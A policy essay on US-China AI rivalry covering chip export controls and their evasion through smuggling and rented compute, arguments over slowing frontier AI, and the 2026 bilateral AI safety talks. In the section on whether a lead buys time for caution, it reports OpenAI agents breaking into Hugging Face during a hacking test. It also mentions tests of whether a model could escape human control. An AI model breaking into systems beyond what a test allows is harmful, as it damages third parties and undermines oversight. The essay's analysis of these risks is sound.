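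| | Likely to last | Could change within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| American strengths | Deep private capital; software used worldwide; partners that make the best chips and chipmaking tools | The lead in frontier models; the size of the lead in compute |
| American weaknesses | Dependence on Chinese materials and electronics factories | Slow growth in electricity supply; few competitive open models |
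| Chinese strengths | Control of critical materials; electronics manufacturing; fast construction of power plants | The popularity of its open models abroad |
| Chinese weaknesses | Lack of the most advanced chipmaking tools | Shortage of fast memory; reliance on copying American models |

China's dominance in strategic materials should last at least until the end of the decade. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and a new rare earth mine elsewhere takes about eight years to open. China also produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, one of these materials, which is used in the fiber-optic cables that data centers need in large quantities.

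China's weakness in chipmaking tools also looks durable, though not permanent. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of chip-printing machine, but commercial use is probably years away. China's position in memory chips could improve sooner. The Chinese company CXMT planned to begin mass-producing an older type of fast memory in 2026, though it had yet to show that it could.

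Open models may be a weaker asset for China than they appear from download figures. Customers can switch models far more easily than they can replace hardware, and free models earn their makers little. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American company could also release a better open model at any time. The US electricity shortage will take longer to fix, because new power plants and grid connections need permits and scarce equipment.

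American capital markets will probably remain deeper than China's, but data-center spending could fall quickly if investors lost patience. The American advantage in chips depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments don't all have the same policy toward China. Washington can use that advantage against Beijing only as long as they cooperate.

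## Chip export controls as a competitive strategy, 2022–2026

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a competitive strategy in AI. They use a lasting strength of the United States and its partners, the ability to design and make the best chips, against a lasting Chinese weakness, the lack of the most advanced chipmaking tools.

But the controls aim mainly at denial. The stated purpose of the latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to prevent foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US security. Any Chinese spending in response is a secondary effect, and Washington may not welcome it. The air defenses Moscow bought to counter American bombers posed very little threat to Americans. But by funding its own chip factories in response to the controls, China may gain the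 computing power that Washington was trying to deny it.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has changed the controls many times. The main steps were:

- October 2022: The bureau restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. A legal summary on JD Supra notes that part of the rule took effect on the day of its release.
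- October 2023: Nvidia had begun selling China chips with slower connections, which put them just under the limits. The bureau answered with three new rules, described in Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). From November, exporters also needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' branches abroad.
- December 2024: The bureau put 140 more organizations on its blacklist, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. It also began to control the fast memory that AI chips need, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains.
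- January 2025: Chip factories had to check their customers more carefully, under a rule covered in Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025). The outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce.
- November 2025: The bureau suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms owned, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).
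- January 2026: Officials had presumed that they would refuse any license for Nvidia's H200 chip. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they began to judge applications case by case.
- November 2026: The bureau extended the controls to Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power abroad, and required licenses for chip exports to five more countries.

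The January 2026 change was the largest loosening, but it came with conditions. According to the Federal Register, exporters had to certify that American customers had enough of the chip, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test it. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from the data-center company Introl, also lists a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume.

Washington had approved up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese company, but by late August ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the following quarter and then stopped shipping them.

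Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the whole period as a steady expansion of the controls "in fits and starts". That is fair for the long run, but the controls changed direction several times in two years, and Ekman had advised backing only programs likely to survive 15 to 20 years of budget fights. In April 2025, for example, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it said it would allow them again. When the terms of supply change every few months, Beijing has a good reason to make chips at home, even if the terms improve.

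### The move

The controls cover both finished chips and the tools for making them. Either control would work badly alone, since Chinese factories could fill the orders if Washington blocked only chips, and Chinese AI companies could keep buying from Nvidia if it blocked only tools.

Chipmaking tools are China's more lasting weakness. The machines that print the finest circuits use extreme ultraviolet light and come only from the Dutch company ASML, which has never been free to ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet machines, which can produce fairly advanced chips but with more steps and more waste.

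In May 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *2028*, the best-known case for the controls. *2028* cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

These percentages compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's, so they can fall even while Huawei's output grows. Huawei's output would have stayed flat if Nvidia's doubled between the two years, and grown by half if Nvidia's tripled. The figures suggest that China is falling further behind, but not that its chip industry has stopped growing. Goujon and colleagues' forecast for Huawei in 2027 also has a very wide range, which shows how little anyone outside China knows about its factories.

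### China's response

Chinese companies stocked up before each new limit. China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, up from about a seventh in 2022. The machines were an older type, but a factory can use them for many years, so controls on new sales take a long time to reduce what China can make.

Others bought chips illegally. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Anthropic describes a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

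The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips.

Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Most of the gap has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records a server's first destination, while China records where it was made, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average,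 far too much for an ordinary machine. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these shipments at about $11 billion or more for 2026.

The price is good evidence that many of the machines contain AI chips, but weaker evidence that all of them were illegal, because Nvidia also made licensed sales in 2026. Those sales came to at most about $3.3 billion from May to October, so they could account for only part of the total.

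Renting restricted chips was simpler than smuggling them and, until November 2026, often legal, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to describe how the Singapore company Megaspeed quickly became a major buyer of AI chips. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington tightened the rules on Chinese-owned companies, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new firm in Singapore. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then signed on as its main customer, lenders provided billions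 of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without needing a license. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

Chinese laboratories also learned to get more out of fewer chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips, when American companies were using tens of thousands. But the chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and could sell legally for about a year. DeepSeek's achievement was therefore due partly to Chinese ingenuity and partly to a badly drawn rule.

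Beijing's strongest response was to restrict its own exports of metals. In August 2023 it began to require licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in December 2024, a day after Washington announced its new chip rules, it banned sales of both to the United States. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed on a truce in which China suspended the rare-earth controls and the United States suspended its new blacklist rule, each for a year.

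This is the clearest case in which a Chinese response made Washington withdraw part of its controls. American planners could have foreseen the response, since China's control of these materials was well known, but the Commerce Department had no mines or refineries to counter it with. The truce also gave China regular opportunities to bargain. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a deadline on the minerals deal was approaching again when Washington issued its November 2026 rule.

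### The counter-response

Two US allies, Japan and the Netherlands, introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Without these controls, Chinese factories could have replaced American machines with Japanese or Dutch ones.

The November 2026 rule deals with renting and smuggling. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 units each. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 would have been almost three times the limit. The rule adds up the computing power of data centers that share work, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several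 sites.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The bureau threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

Suppliers reacted at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled because of the rule by early December (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

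The controls still let Chinese companies buy AI chips inside the United States. McGuire suspects that Megaspeed kept receiving chips this way, through the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, after Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-export from the United States is the largest source of smuggled chips. The November rule also exempts systems that recommend products and videos. Online retailers and social media companies need those systems, but the same chips can train a language model, so an inspector would have to know what they were being used for.

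McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban the export of ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines to China. Both parties support tighter controls. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, describes the senators as "of one mind" on national security. A law would be harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule, so the controls would be steadier than they have been.

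China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened further countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and use data centers abroad mainly to run them.

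### What the controls cost each side

China's national fund for the chip industry is the easiest part of its spending to measure. Beijing set it up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Those who argue that the controls increased Chinese spending often cite the third fund.

However, China would have spent heavily even without the controls. The first two of its three funds predate the 2022 controls, and the second was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. On that assumption, the controls account for at most 44 billion yuan of its size, or about $6 billion.

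This is a rough calculation from a trend with only two points. It may be too low, because Washington restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, a few months before the second fund, and American pressure may have increased that fund too. The national fund is also only part of the total. Williams (2025) reports in *Winning the Defining Contest* that local governments provided two-thirds of China's public money for science and technology in 2022. Even Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, set up a fund that invests in chips. But many of these efforts also began early. The city of Hefei, for example, has been moving its resources into high technology since 2008.

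Other burdens on China are harder to measure but are probably more closely tied to the controls. Smugglers charge for their risk, Chinese AI chips need far more electricity for the same work, and laboratories lose time when they wait months for chips. None of this helps China build a chip industry, so these burdens fit Ekman's idea of hardship better than the chip funds do.

The main loss on the American side is sales. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), a column for investors, puts the market open to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers at $70 billion. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, or $430 billion a year at that rate. Even if Nvidia could have won the whole $70 billion every year, its data-center revenue would have been about 16 percent higher.

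The true loss was probably much smaller while chips were scarce. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year, and China provided only about 2 percent of it in the latest quarter. If other customers were waiting for every chip, Nvidia could sell them the chips it could not sell in China. If demand fell, losing its Chinese customers would cost Nvidia much more.

Partner countries, whose cooperation the controls depend on, may bear more of the burden than the United States. Data-center operators in Asia lose most of the cancelled cloud business. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix lost their standing permission to ship American tools to their factories in China and now need a new license every year, according to Introl. The MATCH Act would take away some of ASML's sales in China.

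These figures are too uncertain to give a useful cost-exchange ratio. The extra Chinese spending might be $6 billion or several times that, and the American loss could be anything from very little to tens of billions of dollars. The case for the controls therefore has to rest on how well they deny China advanced chips.

### Has denial worked?

Anthropic argues that export controls have worked where Washington has enforced them. It considers compute the decisive advantage. Companies need compute to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that lead to better methods, so a lead in compute also becomes a lead in ideas. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them and copying American models. It believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped all three practices.

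The company has an obvious interest, since it competes with Chinese laboratories. But some of its evidence comes from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as Williams reports. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These statements are fairly convincing, because someone who wants the controls lifted gains little by telling Americans that the controls work.

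Critics reply that Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones through four years of controls. Supporters answer that this shows how much has leaked. They may be right, but if they take a wide gap as proof that controls work and a narrow one as proof that controls need more enforcement, no result could count against the controls. Anthropic at least gives a number and a date that people can check.

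The other main criticism is that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Castellano suggests that by keeping Nvidia out, Washington may have given Chinese chipmakers "the one thing subsidies never could", a home market in which customers have to buy from them. Each sale gives Huawei money for research and brings programmers to its software.

Anthropic answers that Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before 2022 and has shown little sign of success. Its cloud executive also dismissed the fear that imports would slow the Chinese effort. The stronger reply is about chipmaking tools. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, extra customers can't raise its output this year, because its factories are the limit. Over ten years, though, the extra revenue could pay for better factories, which makes the critics' case more plausible.

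The dispute therefore depends partly on how soon AI will matter most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this point in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Electricity took decades to change armies and economies, and he expects AI to spread slowly too. If its main effects on national power are ten or more years away, a short lead is worth less, and pushing China to build its own chips and supply chains, beyond the reach of future controls, does more harm. He also notes that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and that the company's paper later moved the date to 2028.

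A reader objected in a comment on the essay that Ding hardly considers what would happen if AI began to improve itself quickly. Ding does mention the possibility, but answers it with the example of a small team at OpenAI that had to spend its Fridays cleaning up code its AI had written. The example is some evidence of how slowly organizations adapt, but much weaker evidence of how fast a laboratory could improve its own models, which is Anthropic's concern.

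Delay and strengthening can both be real, one after the other. To tell which is happening, an assessor would need to look past the gap between models, which also depends on copying and on how fast American laboratories move. Several other things would look different in the two cases:

| What to watch | If the controls have mainly delayed China | If they have strengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| China's total output of advanced chips | Grows slowly, with many defective chips | Grows faster than the trend before 2022 |
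| Chipmaking tools | Factories still depend on foreign machines and repairs | New factories run on Chinese machines |
| Buyers' choices when they can get Nvidia chips freely | They buy Nvidia | Many stay with Huawei |
| Chip exports | Few, because China needs them all | Huawei wins customers abroad |
| Models after foreign compute is cut off | Fall further behind within a year or two | Keep pace |

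The H200 licenses might have shown how many Chinese companies would choose to buy the H200, but too few chips got through to tell. China's chip exports can also be a misleading sign of strength. Anthropic warns that China could sell its own older chips abroad while using smuggled or rented American ones at home, in which case its exports would reflect weak enforcement of the controls.

The November 2026 rule may be the best test so far. If it sharply reduces the computing power that Chinese laboratories rent and smuggle, Anthropic's argument implies that Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027 and 2028. If they don't, either the laboratories got computing power some other way, which might show up in trade figures and data-center records, or computing power matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

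## Whether the doctrine suits a technology that could endanger both rivals

If the chip rule of November 2026 works and Chinese models fall a year or more behind American ones, either country's models could still cause a serious accident. Each side would therefore be better off if the other were careful, as with Schelling's device for preventing nuclear accidents. Competitive strategies mostly deal with cases where one side gains from the other's trouble.

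### Whether a lead buys time for caution

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society might need more time to improve security and oversight, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

A company in a hurry may cut its safety tests short, and others may be harmed as a result. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) treats the attack as a warning of what more capable systems could do. OpenAI's lead over Chinese companies at the time did not prevent the attack.

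Supporters of pressure can reply that a laboratory can be cautious only if it has a large enough lead. A laboratory that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and keep its place, which a one-month lead wouldn't allow.

Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that without American pressure each country has an even chance of winning, and that whoever wins has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both. Suppose also that an American win is worth 100, a disaster 0, and a Chinese win something in between. If pressure raises the chance of an American win to 80 percent and leaves the risk of disaster unchanged, it is worthwhile for anyone who prefers an American win. But if the pressure also makes both sides hurry, and the risk rises to 20 percent, it is worthwhile only for someone who values a Chinese win at less than about 66. The closer someone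 thinks a Chinese victory would be to a disaster, the more reason they have to accept the extra risk.

A lead reduces the risk only if the leader spends it on safety work and knows roughly how much time it has. The leader must also be ahead of everyone, not just China. A laboratory that pauses for six months will lose first place if its nearest American competitor is a month behind, however much export controls slow Chinese companies. Thorbecke thinks American companies feel the strongest pressure from one another.

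The companies recognize the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among them in July that the industry might have to slow down, but that no laboratory could risk doing it alone. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged them all to slow down because models were improving faster than safeguards. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). That is a promising sign for the argument that leaders have room for caution, but an endorsement is easy to give. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the laboratories' competing incentives could make a real slowdown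 unlikely.

Some evidence bears on whether American pressure makes Chinese companies careless. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites a count of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. Chinese practice then improved quickly. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks, DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model.

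This happened while Washington was tightening its chip controls, which counts against the simplest form of the objection. But Chinese companies might have done more with more chips, since safety tests also need computing power.

### What lasts when models improve this fast

Planners in the 1980s looked five to twenty years ahead. In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. Public models had reached tasks of up to 27 hours.

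| Period | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, about how far Chinese models trailed in early 2026 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 12 months, the shortest lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 months, the longest | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 5 years, where planning began in the 1980s | 16.7 | 100,000 times |

The last row is not a usable forecast. Starting from 27 hours, it would give tasks that take one person about 1,400 years of full-time work, and the measure would have lost most of its meaning long before then. But the row shows how little a planner can know about AI models even at the near end of the old planning period.

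The table also shows that a lead measured in months can be misleading. At the current pace, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If the length of tasks that models can handle took twice as long to double, a model six months behind could handle tasks more than half as long as the leader's. So if progress sped up, the gap in ability could grow even while the gap in months stayed the same or shrank a little.

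The things AI depends on, such as mines, chip factories and power plants, change much more slowly than AI itself. They can be lasting strengths in Weinberger's sense, but their value depends on how soon AI matters most, as Ding argued about the chip controls. A strength in AI counts as lasting if it holds for as long as it matters, and nobody knows how long that will be.

This partly answers the objection about pace, because a planner who expects a short contest doesn't need a strength that lasts for decades. It also makes the three-step method harder to use. Chip controls can slow Chinese laboratories within months, but if they also push China toward self-reliance, Washington might not see most of that response for years. By the time it planned the third step, the models it had worried about would be long out of date.

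### Companies make most of the choices

Weinberger had great trouble redirecting the military services' money, even though the services worked for him. In AI, most of the money belongs to companies. Kyle Chan's *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Brookings, 2026) cites estimates that spending on data centers and other computing infrastructure in the United States will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027, compared with a Pentagon budget of $850 billion in 2025. No official decides how much of that spending goes to larger models, cheaper models or safety research. Washington can forbid a sale far more easily than it can order an investment, which may help explain why its AI strategy relies so much on denial.

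Private control has advantages for a competitive strategy. The companies would have invested anyway, so the government benefits from their spending at little extra cost, much as it did with bombers that the Air Force already wanted. Their programs also don't have to survive fifteen years of budget fights. But the companies must keep investors and customers happy, and some of those customers, as in Nvidia's case, may be in China.

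The objection is more serious for safety. A government can't promise a rival that its laboratories will slow down unless it has some way to make them. *Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for this because, it says, the world doesn't have them yet. In September, President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

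Chan and R. David Edelman, a former White House official who joined him on the Brookings podcast, both reject the idea that the two countries are in a simple race. Edelman suspects that in the United States the idea of a race is partly "a rationalization of policy". The podcast's host notes that the Trump administration uses the race to explain why it wants more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. If Edelman is right, some of what looks from Beijing like a strategy against China is part of a domestic American policy debate.

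### How the pressure looks from Beijing

Soviet analysts concluded in 1988 that Washington wanted to bankrupt their country, whatever Carlucci said about American aims. Chinese commentators have reacted similarly to AI policy. Before Washington and Beijing resumed official AI safety talks in 2026 after a two-year halt, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China. In July Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports a Chinese description of the American companies' call for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic".

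A government that thinks its rival is trying to exhaust it may refuse to negotiate, or take risks to catch up before it falls too far behind. The usual remedy is to explain that the aim is limited, but this helps mainly when the rival has misunderstood the policy. Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI are right about much of the policy, because the chip controls are meant to keep advanced computing power out of Chinese hands.

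Thorbecke suggests a more modest remedy, in which each side learns enough about what the other fears, and how it is addressing those fears, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness. Thorbecke quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who warns that otherwise leaders "will understandably assume the worst" about each other's attention to safety.

Americans may be misreading China too. If Beijing's AI+ plan reflects its priorities, China is not sprinting to AGI, and an American laboratory that skips tests to get there first is taking a needless risk. However, the Chinese government could change its priorities, and may already be doing so since the alarm over Mythos.

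### Three ways to live with the rivalry

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks runs an AI safety nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran a company that supplies AI training data at the time. Their premise is that no great power will stand by while a rival builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, and either result would threaten a state that had failed to act.

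Other states would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on the model's training and, if those failed, attack the data centers themselves. A government that expected this would have little reason to try for sole control. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centers far from cities. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and want the United States to compete, including by making more AI chips at home. But they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would provoke this sabotage.

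This position takes the danger of escalation more seriously than most arguments for a large lead. If Chinese leaders think as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, an American lead of two years could persuade them to attack. But a saboteur has to notice the threat in time. A better training method is harder to detect than a new data center, which is easy to see from space, and models now improve a great deal in the months it might take to confirm a suspicion. A government that wasn't sure might act too early and attack a project that was no threat. Beginning with cyberattacks reduces the danger of war but doesn't remove it, because the victim may not know how far the attacker intends to go.

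Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science and security advocacy group, rejects the race altogether. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) draws on a meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese AI expert described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to produce immediate economic and social benefits. By this account, some people in China are interested in AGI, but the idea drives neither Communist Party policy nor most investment. Kulacki argues that Washington has restricted Chinese access to technology since 1989 without slowing China's progress, and that economic rivalry on this scale can lead to war. He wants to return to international rules that limit such competition and build practical channels of communication.

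The weakest part of Kulacki's case is his claim that the restrictions failed. He concedes that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without them, and claims about the Soviet Union face the same problem. His account of Chinese aims also dates from 2025 and rests largely on one unnamed expert. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, has since said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation, so at least one leading Chinese developer takes the prospect of such AI seriously. Tang's remark fits Kulacki's hope for cooperation better than his account of what Chinese companies want.

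The LessWrong essay on net assessment would keep Marshall's method but use it for more than winning. It advises asking, before choosing a competitive strategy, whether the two sides can avoid the competition, limit it or change its form. An assessor would study how the rival's organizations make decisions and what political limits they face. This could rule out some of the worst cases planners otherwise prepare for and show which promises the rival has its own reasons to keep.

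Thorbecke points out that Beijing, famously concerned with control, has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten the Party's grip on power. China's AI safety framework of September 2026 added the risk of losing control of AI. An assessor could therefore take a Chinese promise to keep AI under human control fairly seriously without trusting China in general. A promise not to use rented American chips would deserve much less confidence.

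The essay also suggests looking for ways to get a competitor to take stabilizing actions, such as spending more on safety. This is the old idea of steering a rival's spending, applied to a much better purpose, but it still depends on predicting the rival's response correctly. Knowledge of a rival can also be used either to steady the rivalry or to gain an advantage. If an office learns where Chinese laboratories are vulnerable, its readers may be more interested in those vulnerabilities than in cooperation.

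### Arms control as competition, 1988

The Competitive Strategies Initiative once tried to combine rivalry with negotiation. According to Andre, some people in the Pentagon noticed in the summer of 1987 that the nearly finished treaty on intermediate-range missiles might also restrict conventional weapons they considered among the West's best. They expected Moscow to try this again, using arms control to delay or ban the sensors and precision weapons that Task Force I recommended if it couldn't afford to match them.

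Kloske, the head of the steering group, started a separate program on the problem, and Weinberger's council, by then under Carlucci, first discussed it on February 19, 1988. The planners listed Western technologies that deserved special protection, along with likely Soviet objectives and proposals. They also wanted to identify Soviet capabilities that the West should try to limit, and to work out the later consequences of American proposals before anyone presented them. Carlucci received a paper with the results on May 10, and the council returned to the subject at each of its remaining meetings.

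The planners concluded that arms control was both cooperative and competitive. This is sensible, and a government that knows what it must keep can bargain more freely over everything else. But in Andre's account, they sorted weapons by which side each one helped and had no list of dangers that both sides would want to reduce, such as false alarms. A Soviet negotiator who saw the lists would have had good reason to look for a trick in every American proposal. The LessWrong essay warns that governments that pursue arms control for advantage often fail to get any.

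Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty anyway in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles in the ranges it covered, including those with conventional warheads, so the United States accepted the kind of limit these planners disliked.

### The talks of 2026

American officials have also kept their most valuable advantage in AI, chips, out of negotiations with China. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes a similar exclusion after a summit in May, when the two governments set up a forum for trade in less sensitive goods but left out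 chips, AI and export controls.

The results came slowly. On September 25, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that there was no formal AI agreement. The next day, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On November 10, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

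Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, and three days after that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unsettled. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that, on the day they met, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

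Bessent presented an understanding on military AI as a major achievement of the trip, but Thorbecke called it the lowest bar imaginable. Bessent's descriptions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) don't quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order might break the first rule but satisfy the second. China's official account said only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

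These talks show that competition and some agreed limits can coexist, at least for a few months. Xi still met Trump three days after new chip controls, and Bessent said that the rivalry would not affect the understanding on military AI. But neither side has yet given up anything it wanted. An alert channel is valuable for the same reason as Schelling's device, and it requires almost no sacrifice from either side. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can pursue such cooperation without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing down.

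Exchanging testing methods will be harder. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid reveals something to the other side about how to do it, and perhaps about how well the models of the country sharing the test perform. The two governments could start with tests for loss of control, which are less useful to an attacker.

Thorbecke wants safety kept apart from the economic contest so that neither side can trade it for tariff cuts or chips. This makes small agreements easier, but the separation probably can't last if the two countries ever want to slow frontier development together. To check such an agreement, each would have to know roughly how much computing power the other's laboratories were using, and where. Chinese companies that smuggle or rent restricted chips have a strong reason to hide their computing power, because American officials could use the same information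 to enforce export controls. Washington might then have to offer some relief from the controls in return for inspections.
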